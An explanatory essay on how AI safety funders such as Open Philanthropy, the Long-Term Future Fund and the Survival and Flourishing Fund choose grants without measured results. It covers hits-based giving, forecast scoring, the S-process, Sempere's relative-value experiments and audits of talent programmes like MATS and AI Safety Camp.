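# Can the impact of AI safety grants and organizations be evaluated?

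## How AI safety funders choose grants without measured results

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing very large-scale harm, including human extinction. A few philanthropic funders supply much of its money and have given hundreds of millions of dollars so far. Many of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a major funder. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was funded by donations, made mostly small grants until a new fund replaced it in August 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

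Effective altruists usually compare charities against the work of GiveWell, which publishes detailed cost-effectiveness analyses, mostly in global health. Because people die of malaria every year, researchers can compare death rates in places with and without malaria nets, and use the difference to calculate a net charity's cost per life saved. An AI catastrophe would be a single event, and it has not happened. If it never happens, that won't show which grants helped, and some grants may have lowered the odds even if it does happen.

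Funders want to know a grant's counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. They can estimate this before the outcome is known (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post). In AI safety, even ex post estimates rely on proxies, such as papers or job placements, which funders can measure in place of the outcome that matters.

An evaluator has to find out whether the grantee did the work, whether the work was good, whether the grant caused it, and whether it reduced the risk. Suppose a fund pays a graduate student to spend a year on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and the student publishes a paper. Anyone can check that the paper exists, but judging its quality takes expertise. To find out what the grant caused, the evaluator has to estimate what the student would have done without the money,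 which might have been the same research on a university stipend. Whether the paper lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on decisions other people make over the following years.

It can be unclear even whether a grant will help or do harm. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy knew little about what would help when it entered the field in 2015. They cite a 2020 post by their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who asked whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by shifting AI development to states with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy responded by funding academic research, new institutions and training, and by backing people who disagreed with one another. Two groups it funded later published papers with conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier.

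### Research that works and research that people respect

*How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for calling research good. The first, which Ruby calls direct evaluation, is that the research works. For example, a method for calculating orbits is good because it lets its inventor predict where satellites will go. The second is that the people whose opinion counts agree that the research is good. Ruby thinks only the second is available for research on aligning superintelligent AI (making systems far more capable than humans act as people want), because nobody has yet aligned such a system. On this view, calling alignment research good is a prediction that it will help.

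Ruby calls the second route eigen-evaluation, after the mathematics behind PageRank, the Google algorithm that ranks a web page highly when other highly ranked pages link to it. If all researchers started with equal votes and judged each other's work, those who earned respect would get heavier votes in the next round. After several rounds, a few leading figures would carry much of the weight because others, including earlier leading figures, had approved of them.

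Plenty of safety research produces visible results, such as experiments that steer a model's behaviour or catch it in something like deception. Ruby argues that these aren't the outcome people care about, and that their relevance to superintelligent systems is still a prediction. That seems right, though such results do show whether a technique works on today's models.

Ruby regards peer evaluation as perhaps the best method available, but one with much more room for error. It gets worse as people stop contributing their own judgments and start deferring to whoever is popular. It is also hard on newcomers, because an unknown researcher with a new idea about alignment has to persuade people, whereas an unknown inventor could prove a theory of flight by building a machine that flew. One commenter objected that alignment researchers should converge on answers through arguments anyone can check,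 without regard to reputation, as a room of people would when multiplying 67 by 23. The commenter thought a field that relies mainly on reputation has gone wrong. Ruby partly conceded the point about arithmetic but doubted that it extends to alignment research.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) write-up, the fund manager Oliver Habryka explained a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are ways to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka thought such work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but admired how Turner went about research and trusted other researchers who were excited about the results. According to the write-up, Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant without their endorsement. In the same round, another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended three $30,000 grants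 for independent research and said each time that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the field, would assess the quality of the work. MIRI was also a grantee in that round, receiving $50,000.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016, Open Philanthropy published its general argument for funding without strong evidence. The argument starts from expected value, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder that cares only about expected value should value the two grants equally.

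Hits-based giving means funding many projects that are likely to fail because a few large successes are expected to justify the whole. Philanthropy has had such successes before. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which by some accounts saved over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. If a few successes on that scale account for most of the good that philanthropy does, a funder can accept many failures. Open Philanthropy, which takes this approach, said it was open to work more than 90% likely to fail.

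Open Philanthropy did not require strong evidence for a grant, because good evidence is expensive to gather and an idea that already has it has probably attracted other funders. It also did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because it feared staff would avoid grants that were hard to explain. Critics later asked AI safety funders for written criteria. Open Philanthropy also accepted some risk of intellectual bubbles. Its specialists were often friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants, and it acknowledged that this greatly raised the risk of losing objectivity. It asked staff to disclose such ties to decision-makers and look for counterarguments, but it thought that avoiding these grants altogether would mean missing too many of its best opportunities.

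Open Philanthropy expected many observers to find it overconfident and underinformed, and acknowledged that they might be right. An outsider who sees thin evidence, friendly experts and a string of failures can't easily tell whether a hits-based funder is good.

The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the example of the 500 and the 5,000 but uses it more cautiously. The funder now suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats that as a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants in some cases. Senior leaders formally approve grants, but in practice they often defer to the specialists who know a cause best, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days. Staff don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like.

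Success is easier to verify in some causes than in others. Coefficient Giving names three of its own hits: early support for the protein-design laboratory of David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize; the movement to loosen zoning rules, which won new laws in California and New York; and campaigns that secured cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. Someone outside these fields can verify each of them, but none is an AI safety grant. An AI safety grantee can meet clear goals, such as publishing an evaluation or hiring four researchers, without anyone learning whether the risk fell.

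### What twenty failures can tell a funder

Suppose, generously, that everyone could recognise a hit. A good funder picks hits a tenth of the time and a worse one picks them a twentieth of the time, and each grant succeeds or fails independently of the rest. The chance that the good funder makes 20 grants and gets no hits is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

and for the worse funder it is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

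A funder that is twice as good as its rival will still see all 20 of its grants fail about one time in eight. Someone who initially thought a funder was equally likely to be either type should, after seeing 20 failures, put about 75% on the worse type. That is some evidence, but few people would close a grant programme because of it. If both funders make 20 grants each and an observer counts the successes, the better funder has more only about 61% of the time. They tie 21% of the time, and the worse funder has more about 17% of the time.

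Hits are also hard to recognise, which makes this worse. An observer who notices only half of them will think a funder with a 10% hit rate has a 5% hit rate. More grants would help, but they take years to produce results, and by then the staff, the strategy and the technology may all have changed.

### Forecasts

Very successful grants are too rare to learn from quickly, so a funder can try to learn from smaller outcomes. Open Philanthropy has said that its grants rely crucially on subjective judgments about evidence, grantees, and what would happen with and without the money. It therefore asks grant investigators to include predictions with probabilities in their write-ups and to score them later.

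*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers predictions across all of the funder's causes up to March 2022. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. The scored predictions were reasonably well calibrated, so events given a 40% chance, for example, happened about 40% of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were just eight of them.

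Calibration alone is easy to get. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question will be perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen, and will be of no use to anyone. The Brier score also takes account of whether the forecasts separate what happens from what doesn't:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.250. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Poor calibration added almost nothing to their score. Their weakness was resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, where they scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A plausible explanation, which Prieto passes on, is that investigators produced most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

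Even this modest result may be too favorable, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too and could have judged ambiguous outcomes generously. Another 487 predictions were overdue but unscored, and Prieto warns against treating the scored ones as a random sample. For AI safety, the subject matter of the predictions is a bigger limitation. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. The first prediction is about a proxy and the second is about peer opinion, so a funder could become excellent at both kinds and still be wrong about which grants make AI safer.

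Forecasting is also hard to make useful in fields where results are measured better. GiveWell (2024) checked 198 of its own resolved forecasts and found its score reasonable, but concluded that it had a lot of work to do before forecasting was worthwhile for its research. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions about the outcomes of grants.

### Scores at the Long-Term Future Fund

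Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, at an average of $34,600. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh described its procedure in 2023. The fund manager responsible for each application, called the principal investigator, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average cleared a threshold.

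The LTFF's funding threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9. It rose because donations had fallen while applications had grown in number and quality. To show donors what this meant, Zhang and Parikh wrote fictional applications based on real ones and sorted them by how much money the fund would need before it could approve them. A four-month, $7,500 stipend for a physics doctoral student moving into AI safety would qualify even at 2.9. An $85,000 grant for a computer scientist whose earlier, fund-supported study of machine-learning safety had produced no substantial results would qualify at 2.0 but not at 2.5. The LTFF could therefore approve an application in the summer of 2022 and reject the same one a year later without anyone changing their opinion of it, so its record of approvals partly reflects how much money it had.

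The scores are also a poor guide to how much better one grant was than another. Managers mainly wanted to know whether an application was above or below the funding line, and they spent little effort on precision once that was obvious. They did not try to track explicit cost-effectiveness. They did not consider a grant that scored 4 to be worth twice a grant that scored 2, so adding up the scores would not give the value of the portfolio. The procedure also did not require a second score once the work was finished.

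The fund's successor is the new Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds describes as early-stage, fast and "tolerant of failure". Giving What We Can says on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page that it has not yet evaluated the new fund. It lists the fund anyway, partly because it thinks specialist grantmakers are the best option for donors in a field where impact is hard to measure.

### The S-process

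The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives a single enthusiast much more power than the LTFF, where a lukewarm colleague could pull down an average. The SFF calls its procedure the S-process, short for "Simulation Process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A group of recommenders reads the applications. For each applicant, every recommender draws up a marginal value function, which states how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has already received a given amount. An algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating money from each one's share to wherever that recommender places the highest value on the next dollar. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their numbers and run the simulation again. The funder sets similar functions for the recommenders, which determine how far to defer to each, and can adjust the final amounts.

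A made-up example shows how stated values determine grant amounts. Two recommenders each have $200,000 to give out in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much they value giving the first and second $100,000 to each of three organisations.

| Organisation | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, then 8 | 0, then 0 | 5, then 4 |
| B | 0, then 0 | 10, then 8 | 5, then 4 |
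| C | 7, then 6 | 7, then 6 | 7, then 6 |

Recommender 1 uses both turns on A, because even the second step at A (8) beats the first step at C (7). Recommender 2 does the same with B. A and B get $200,000 each, and C, the only organisation that both recommenders like, gets nothing. If the algorithm had used the average column, C would have received $200,000 and the other two $100,000 each. The SFF intends this effect. It says that the process generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

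In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a simulated participant, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", to its twelve human recommenders, who worked in three tracks. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the simulated recommender used the average of everyone's functions for valuing grants and directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. About $29 million of that total went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

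Two organisations could have ended up with very different sums under a different rule for combining the same opinions. PIBBSS, a research organisation, got a recommendation of $1,014,000. Of that, $1,002,000 came from the three people in the track on AI and freedom, $12,000 from the six people in the main track, and nothing from the synthetic average. FAR AI, another research group, got a recommendation of $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the synthetic average. In both cases, most of the money was a pledge to match outside donations.

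The S-process makes recommenders put numbers on their opinions and exposes disagreements that a committee might smooth over, but the numbers are still estimates made in advance. A repeat grant gives some information, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders every round and warns past grantees that new recommenders may see their work differently. But it is still only a second opinion about impact that hasn't been measured. Outsiders also can't easily learn whose opinions to trust. The 2025 announcement breaks the amounts down by track but not by recommender, and three of the twelve recommenders chose to stay anonymous.

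## The experiment comparing Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's scores don't show how much better one grant was than another. In 2022 Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), twice asked informed people to estimate this. They gave relative values, which state the worth of one item as a multiple of another's. Someone who has no idea how much a grant lowered the risk of catastrophe may still feel able to judge that it did ten times as much good as another grant.

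### A trial with fifteen documents

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) describes the first attempt in March. Six researchers spent one to two hours each comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. A well-regarded paper from the middle of the range was the reference, with a value of 1.

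The six ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which put the top document at about 126,000 times the value of the bottom one. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about 4 trillion. In the comments, Leech defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the book *Superintelligence* and a stub article on a wiki by multiplying three guesses: the book had 100,000 times as many readers, covered an issue more than 1,000 times as important, and made 1,000 times as many new points.

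Participants also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons of neighbouring documents implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. Linch Zhang, another participant, admitted having very little intuition about what a piece of research had caused without first thinking about it deeply. Sempere had hoped to build a unit of research value from the group's answers but gave up for the time being, and guessed that EA funders were just as inconsistent.

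Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, later fitted a statistical model to the same answers. Let $\beta_i$ be the logarithm of document $i$'s value to a given person, and $d_{ij}$ that person's answer when comparing $i$ with $j$. Then

$$\ln d_{ij} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sigma\,\epsilon_{ij}$$

where $\epsilon_{ij}$ is random noise and $\sigma$ measures how noisy the person is. Linear regression finds the values that best fit all the answers at once, so nobody has to be consistent. Moss advises people not to try, because an answer adjusted to match earlier ones is no longer an independent measurement.

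For five of the six people, $\sigma$ was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer differed from the person's own overall view by a factor of two or three. Leech's was 2.22, a factor of nine, but dropping four odd answers reduced it to 0.87. Moss's fit also gives Leech a range of about 9 orders of magnitude, so the figure of 12.6 is partly due to how Sempere combined the answers.

Moss measured the agreement among the six at 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and was impressed. The choice of documents probably raised that figure, because almost anyone would rate Shannon's paper far above a forum comment, and that alone produces much agreement on a logarithmic scale. Grants that one funder picked in one year are likely to be closer in value and harder to tell apart. Even for Shannon's paper, the group's 95% interval ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference paper.

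### Nine grants, two methods

Sempere (2022) applied the idea to AI safety that September in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. Participants compared the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. They were friends or colleagues whose judgment Sempere trusted and who already knew something about the grants. Leech, Yagudin, Jaime Sevilla and Ozzie Gooen had also taken part in the March trial, while Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant were new.

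| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 |
| Oxford University, global politics of AI | $429,770 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, scholarships | about $159,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining programme | $150,000 |
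| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University, machine-learning security | $100,000 |

Sempere lists amounts for eight of the nine grants, omitting the scholarships. The scholarship figure comes from Open Philanthropy, which reported scholarship support for two AI researchers in 2018, apparently the same grant. The nine grants total about $4.1 million.

Participants estimated each grant's counterfactual value four years after Open Philanthropy made it, so even an excellent project could rate low if it would have been funded anyway. They gave their estimates as ranges, where "1 to 10" meant a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a 90% chance that the value was between 1 and 10.

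They first used the app from March. Sevilla, for example, judged the Oxford grant to be worth 100 to 1,000 times the grant to Ought, a research organisation, because he thought the Oxford group's work was good and Ought's was not as good. The average of that range is about 400. But Sevilla also judged the AI Impacts grant to be worth around 109 times the Ought grant, and the Oxford grant around 40 times the AI Impacts grant, which would make the Oxford grant worth more than 4,000 times the Ought grant.

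The second method was a tree of estimates. Participants compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and then the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. The top of the tree was the reduction in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One participant thought a year of Christiano's work reduced this risk by 0.03%, and another found the tree painful to fill in.

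Five people completed both methods, which gave 45 pairs of ranges, each pair from one person about one grant. In 19 of the pairs, the two ranges did not overlap, which greatly surprised Sempere. When two ranges for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one of them must miss the true value, whatever that value is. So at least 19 of the 90 ranges (21%) were wrong, whereas 90% intervals should miss only 10% of the time. Participants sometimes gave 80% intervals instead, which may explain part of the excess.

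It was also unclear whether the ranges described a grant's expected value or its actual value. Suppose a participant thought a grant had an 80% chance of being worth nothing and a 20% chance of being worth 50 units. They could write "about 10", the expected value, or "0 to 50", the range of possible actual values. Sempere doesn't remember telling participants which to give. One commenter would have preferred single numbers for this reason. Sempere replied that ranges are easier to combine and show disagreements that single numbers don't.

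The method also worked poorly for grants that might have done harm. Sempere combined estimates with the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6, but −4 and 9 don't have one, because −36 has no real square root. Calling one grant "ten times as valuable" as another also means little if one of them made things worse. This is a serious weakness in a field where experts can disagree about whether a project helps or harms.

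### Value and value per dollar

After seeing their two sets of estimates side by side, participants gave a first best guess, rescaled so that each person's nine grants added up to 100. The participant listed as researcher 4 gave 71 units to the Oxford grant and 21.2 to the scholarships, making Oxford 3.3 times as valuable. But the Oxford grant also cost 2.7 times as much. The ratio of value per dollar is

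$$\frac{71/429{,}770}{21.2/159{,}000} \approx 1.2$$

which is close to a tie, given how noisy the estimates are. The other seven grants shared the remaining 7.8 units and cost $3,555,000 between them. According to researcher 4, then, 86% of the money bought 8% of the value.

Many of the other participants also assigned most of the value to one grant and thought several were close to worthless. A hits-based funder would expect this pattern, though the experiment shows only which grants the participants believed were hits.

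### Agreement after the discussion

About a month later, the participants discussed the grants for an hour, except for one person who only read the notes. They then divided roughly 100 units among the grants again, and this time they mostly agreed. All six final ranges for the Oxford grant overlapped, though wide ranges overlap easily. The narrowest ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. One person's range included negative values, running from −16 to 54.

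It's hard to tell how much the discussion changed participants' minds, because they accidentally gave means before it and medians after it. Someone whose range is 1 to 100 has a mean of about 27 and a median of 10, so their number would fall by more than half even if they hadn't changed their mind. A commenter also noticed that researcher 3's final range for the AI fellowship was 250 to 320, which doesn't include their median of 35.

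Sempere took the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, citing Aumann's agreement theorem. It holds that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. But Sempere also listed social pressure and groupthink as possible causes, and a simple model shows why they matter. Suppose each of six people is typically off by an amount $s$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

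$$\text{spread of opinions} = s\sqrt{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{error of the average} = s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{6}}$$

With independent errors ($\rho = 0$), the spread is $s$ and the average is off by $0.41s$. With a correlation of 0.9, the group looks much more united, with a spread of $0.32s$, but its average is much less accurate, with an error of $0.96s$. A discussion in which people share facts can reduce $s$, which shrinks both the spread and the error of the average. The spread also shrinks when people defer to the most confident speaker, but this raises $\rho$ and makes the average less accurate.

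The participants' errors were likely to be correlated even before anyone spoke, because Sempere had chosen them from one social circle and sent them all a briefing that mixed facts about the grants with Sempere's own opinions of them. Some participants complained about the opinions and others found them useful. Sempere regretted the design but wasn't very worried, arguing that anchoring may not matter if the output is accurate, just as it may not matter if forecasters anchor on a base rate (how often similar things have happened before). Eli Lifland, who had commented on a draft, objected that forecasters should find their own base rates, and that Sempere thought the anchor was accurate because the opinions were Sempere's. Lifland's argument is stronger, because the accuracy of the output was in doubt.

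Leech had proposed a discussion round in March, but warned that it would be less useful if some people were more persuasive, more easily swayed or of higher status than others. One participant in the September experiment attributed the convergence to common sense and to people moving points between grants, not to the pairwise comparisons. Cousens cites studies suggesting that decisions on research grants based on peer review may be little better than random, even when review committees are involved.

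Sempere suggested checking the results against a second group's independent estimates. That would show whether the answers depend on who took part, but a second group from the same field could share the first group's mistakes. Another option is to score reviewers' forecasts, as Open Philanthropy does with its staff's. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed this for science funding, but forecasts about AI safety grants would again mostly concern proxies.

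### What it would cost to evaluate every grant

The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, including Sempere's preparation and write-up. At $100 an hour, that is at most $4,000 to assess $4.1 million in grants. Sempere guessed that EA funders made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and calculated that evaluating them all this way would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff.

This is probably too low. Sempere picked people who already knew the grants because the research would otherwise have taken too long. Hardly anyone knows what became of a typical $30,000 grant to an individual. One participant, who called the results mediocre but liked the approach, wanted evaluators to gather far more data first, such as a table of everything people in a funded programme had produced. Lifland preferred to evaluate whole organisations and research agendas in depth.

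### An explicit calculation for the Oxford group

Sempere also estimated the impact of the Oxford group, known as GovAI, directly in units of existential risk. The calculation follows one route to impact: someone builds AGI (AI with roughly human-level general abilities) before 2030, this happens in Britain, the company that builds it is DeepMind, and GovAI's work makes it more likely to go well. Sempere first gave each step a single number and then a range.

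| Step | Single number | Range | Mean of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| In Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25.1% |
| By DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89.0% |
| Gain in the chance that it goes well | 5 points (50% to 55%) | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Reduction in existential risk, recalculated | 0.162% | | 0.052% |
| Reduction that Sempere printed | 0.081% | | 0.52% |

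The single numbers multiply to

$$0.12 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.00162$$

or 0.162%, exactly twice the printed figure. Multiplying by the initial 50% as well reproduces the printed figure, but that would be correct only if GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 52.5%.

For the ranges, the mean of a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from $a$ to $b$ is

$$\sqrt{ab}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln(b/a)}{3.29}\right)^{2}\right)$$

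For the last step, this gives $0.01 \times e^{0.98} \approx 0.027$, or 2.6 percentage points once one cuts off values above 100%, as Sempere did. Sempere treated the steps as independent, so their means can be multiplied:

$$0.090 \times 0.251 \times 0.890 \times 0.026 \approx 0.00052$$

This is 0.052%, a tenth of the printed 0.52%. Using ranges made the estimate about three times lower, but Sempere believed it had made the estimate about six times higher.

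The post later gives the reduction as 0.72% and values it at $7.2 billion to $72 billion, based on Zhang's estimate that a 0.01% reduction in existential risk is worth $100 million to $1 billion. At 0.052%, the value would be $520 million to $5.2 billion. That is still far more than GovAI's budget, so Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds after the corrections.

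The estimated 5-point gain rested mainly on one encouraging sign, that GovAI's Allan Dafoe had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere called the estimate very crude and could imagine a better one falling below half a point or above five. Lifland thought the calculation was too optimistic and left out GovAI's most important contribution, building up the field of AI governance.

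People can have this argument because the steps are visible. Anyone can find the arithmetic slips, and someone who now puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at 50% can replace the 12% with that and get 0.675%. Researcher 4's 71 units can't be broken down this way, so another evaluator who disagreed with the number wouldn't know whether the disagreement was about the quality of the research, its influence or what would have happened without the grant.

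### When each method is worth using

For important decisions, Sempere recommended modelling the path from grant to impact, which is slower. Purely relative estimates seemed better suited to lower-level decisions, quick first evaluations where none existed, and finding out where people disagree. An explicit model may take too much work to be worthwhile for a small grant, though Sempere hoped that reusable templates would reduce the work. Language models may also help. *Introducing Squiggle AI* presents a later tool that uses one to write estimates in Squiggle, QURI's programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers.

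Sempere still saw some promise in relative values as a way to record estimates, however people arrive at them. If evaluators change their minds about how large or valuable the future is, every absolute estimate changes, but the ratios between projects may stay about the same. QURI's *Relative value functions* (2023) proposed writing relative values as small computer programs and announced software for doing so.

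Others have kept asking for comparisons. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how respondents traded off AI projects. A commenter who analysed the answers found them fairly coherent, with support for policy work, outreach and technical research each forming a cluster. The commenter noted that this doesn't make the values correct. Another commenter complained that one item, a 5% improvement in US AI policy, was so vague that any clarification would change the answer drastically.

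In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) measures projects in multiples of a funding bar, the value of the least good project still worth funding. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to a new one worth ten times as much creates $9 million of value, while funding a $1 million project at 1.5 times the bar, or stopping one at half the bar, creates only $500,000. If that's right, evaluators don't need precise estimates for most grants. The March participants' estimates typically differed from their own views by a factor of two or three. An error that large is enough to confuse a project at 1.5 times the bar with one at half the bar, but a project at ten times the bar should be easier to spot.

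## Tracing what grantees and training programmes achieved

Before running the comparison experiments, Sempere had tried looking up what grantees did with their money. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers the LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched quickly for each grantee on Google and two online forums, contacted only a few people, and judged whether each project had done as well as expected.

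| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The six grants in the "very little information" row make a big difference to the result. If all six failed, the share of the money that went to grants at least as successful as expected is

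$$\frac{325{,}750}{803{,}650} \approx 41\%$$

and if all six succeeded, it is

$$\frac{325{,}750 + 287{,}900}{803{,}650} \approx 76\%.$$

Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. Counting those grants as unknown as well widens the range to 33–81%.

Grantees who left no trace online may still have produced work. Sempere initially assumed they had produced nothing, but following up on some of the grants revealed work that was unpublished or just hard to find.

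Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter's first reaction to the same table was that the fund wasn't taking enough risk. The table can't show which view is right because it compares each grant with its own goals, so a small workshop that went to plan counts as much as a research project that changed the field. Another commenter noted that a single grant could account for 99% of the impact.

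Sempere published two of the individual assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine made in the following two years averaged 107,000. If Miles received the same amount each year, the grants cost about 8 cents a view (Sempere says 7). Allowing for Miles's other income, Sempere thought even 30 cents would be cheap, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But the value of the videos depends mainly on whether they lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, and Sempere had no measure of that.

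The other example was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere doesn't speak Russian and relied largely on the organiser, who said the grant had kept the centre running until 2020.

Sempere shared the full set of assessments with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful, but did not publish it. Most of the grantees had probably taken reasonable risks, and a public verdict of failure could hurt them even if it was fair. The assessments were also speculative, and a mistake would harm the person it was about. These are good reasons not to publish, especially when the grantees are individuals, but donors cannot check which grants Sempere counted as failures.

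### What training programmes publish

Programmes that train AI safety researchers are easier to study than individual grantees, because they take in dozens of people at a time and many of their graduates end up in jobs that anyone can look up. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined what 17 of these programmes had published about their results.

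| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for its survey of outcomes | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it did not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. Thomas-Walters puts total spending on training programmes like BlueDot's at $70 million or more.

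MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, was among the more open programmes. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were working on alignment or a closely related field. That is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni, so the share among all alumni could be from 36% to 90%, depending on what those who didn't respond were doing.

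In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 75%, MATS was responsible for between 16% and 59% of the publications, depending on how many respondents gave each answer. That range assumes everyone judged their own case perfectly.

Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30% of alumni in the survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be reporting its skill at picking people as the effect of its training. That worry is reasonable, but the 30% figure is weak evidence for it, because people who would take part unpaid may still need a mentor.

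AI Safety Camp, which puts people into short research projects, was the only programme in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked at 101 participants from three online camps. They found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they counted 8 (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

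Their survey gave a much wider range. Four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, so they estimated that each new researcher costs $6,000 to $60,000. At the survey's lowest rate, a $300,000 camp would cost about $187,000 per new researcher.

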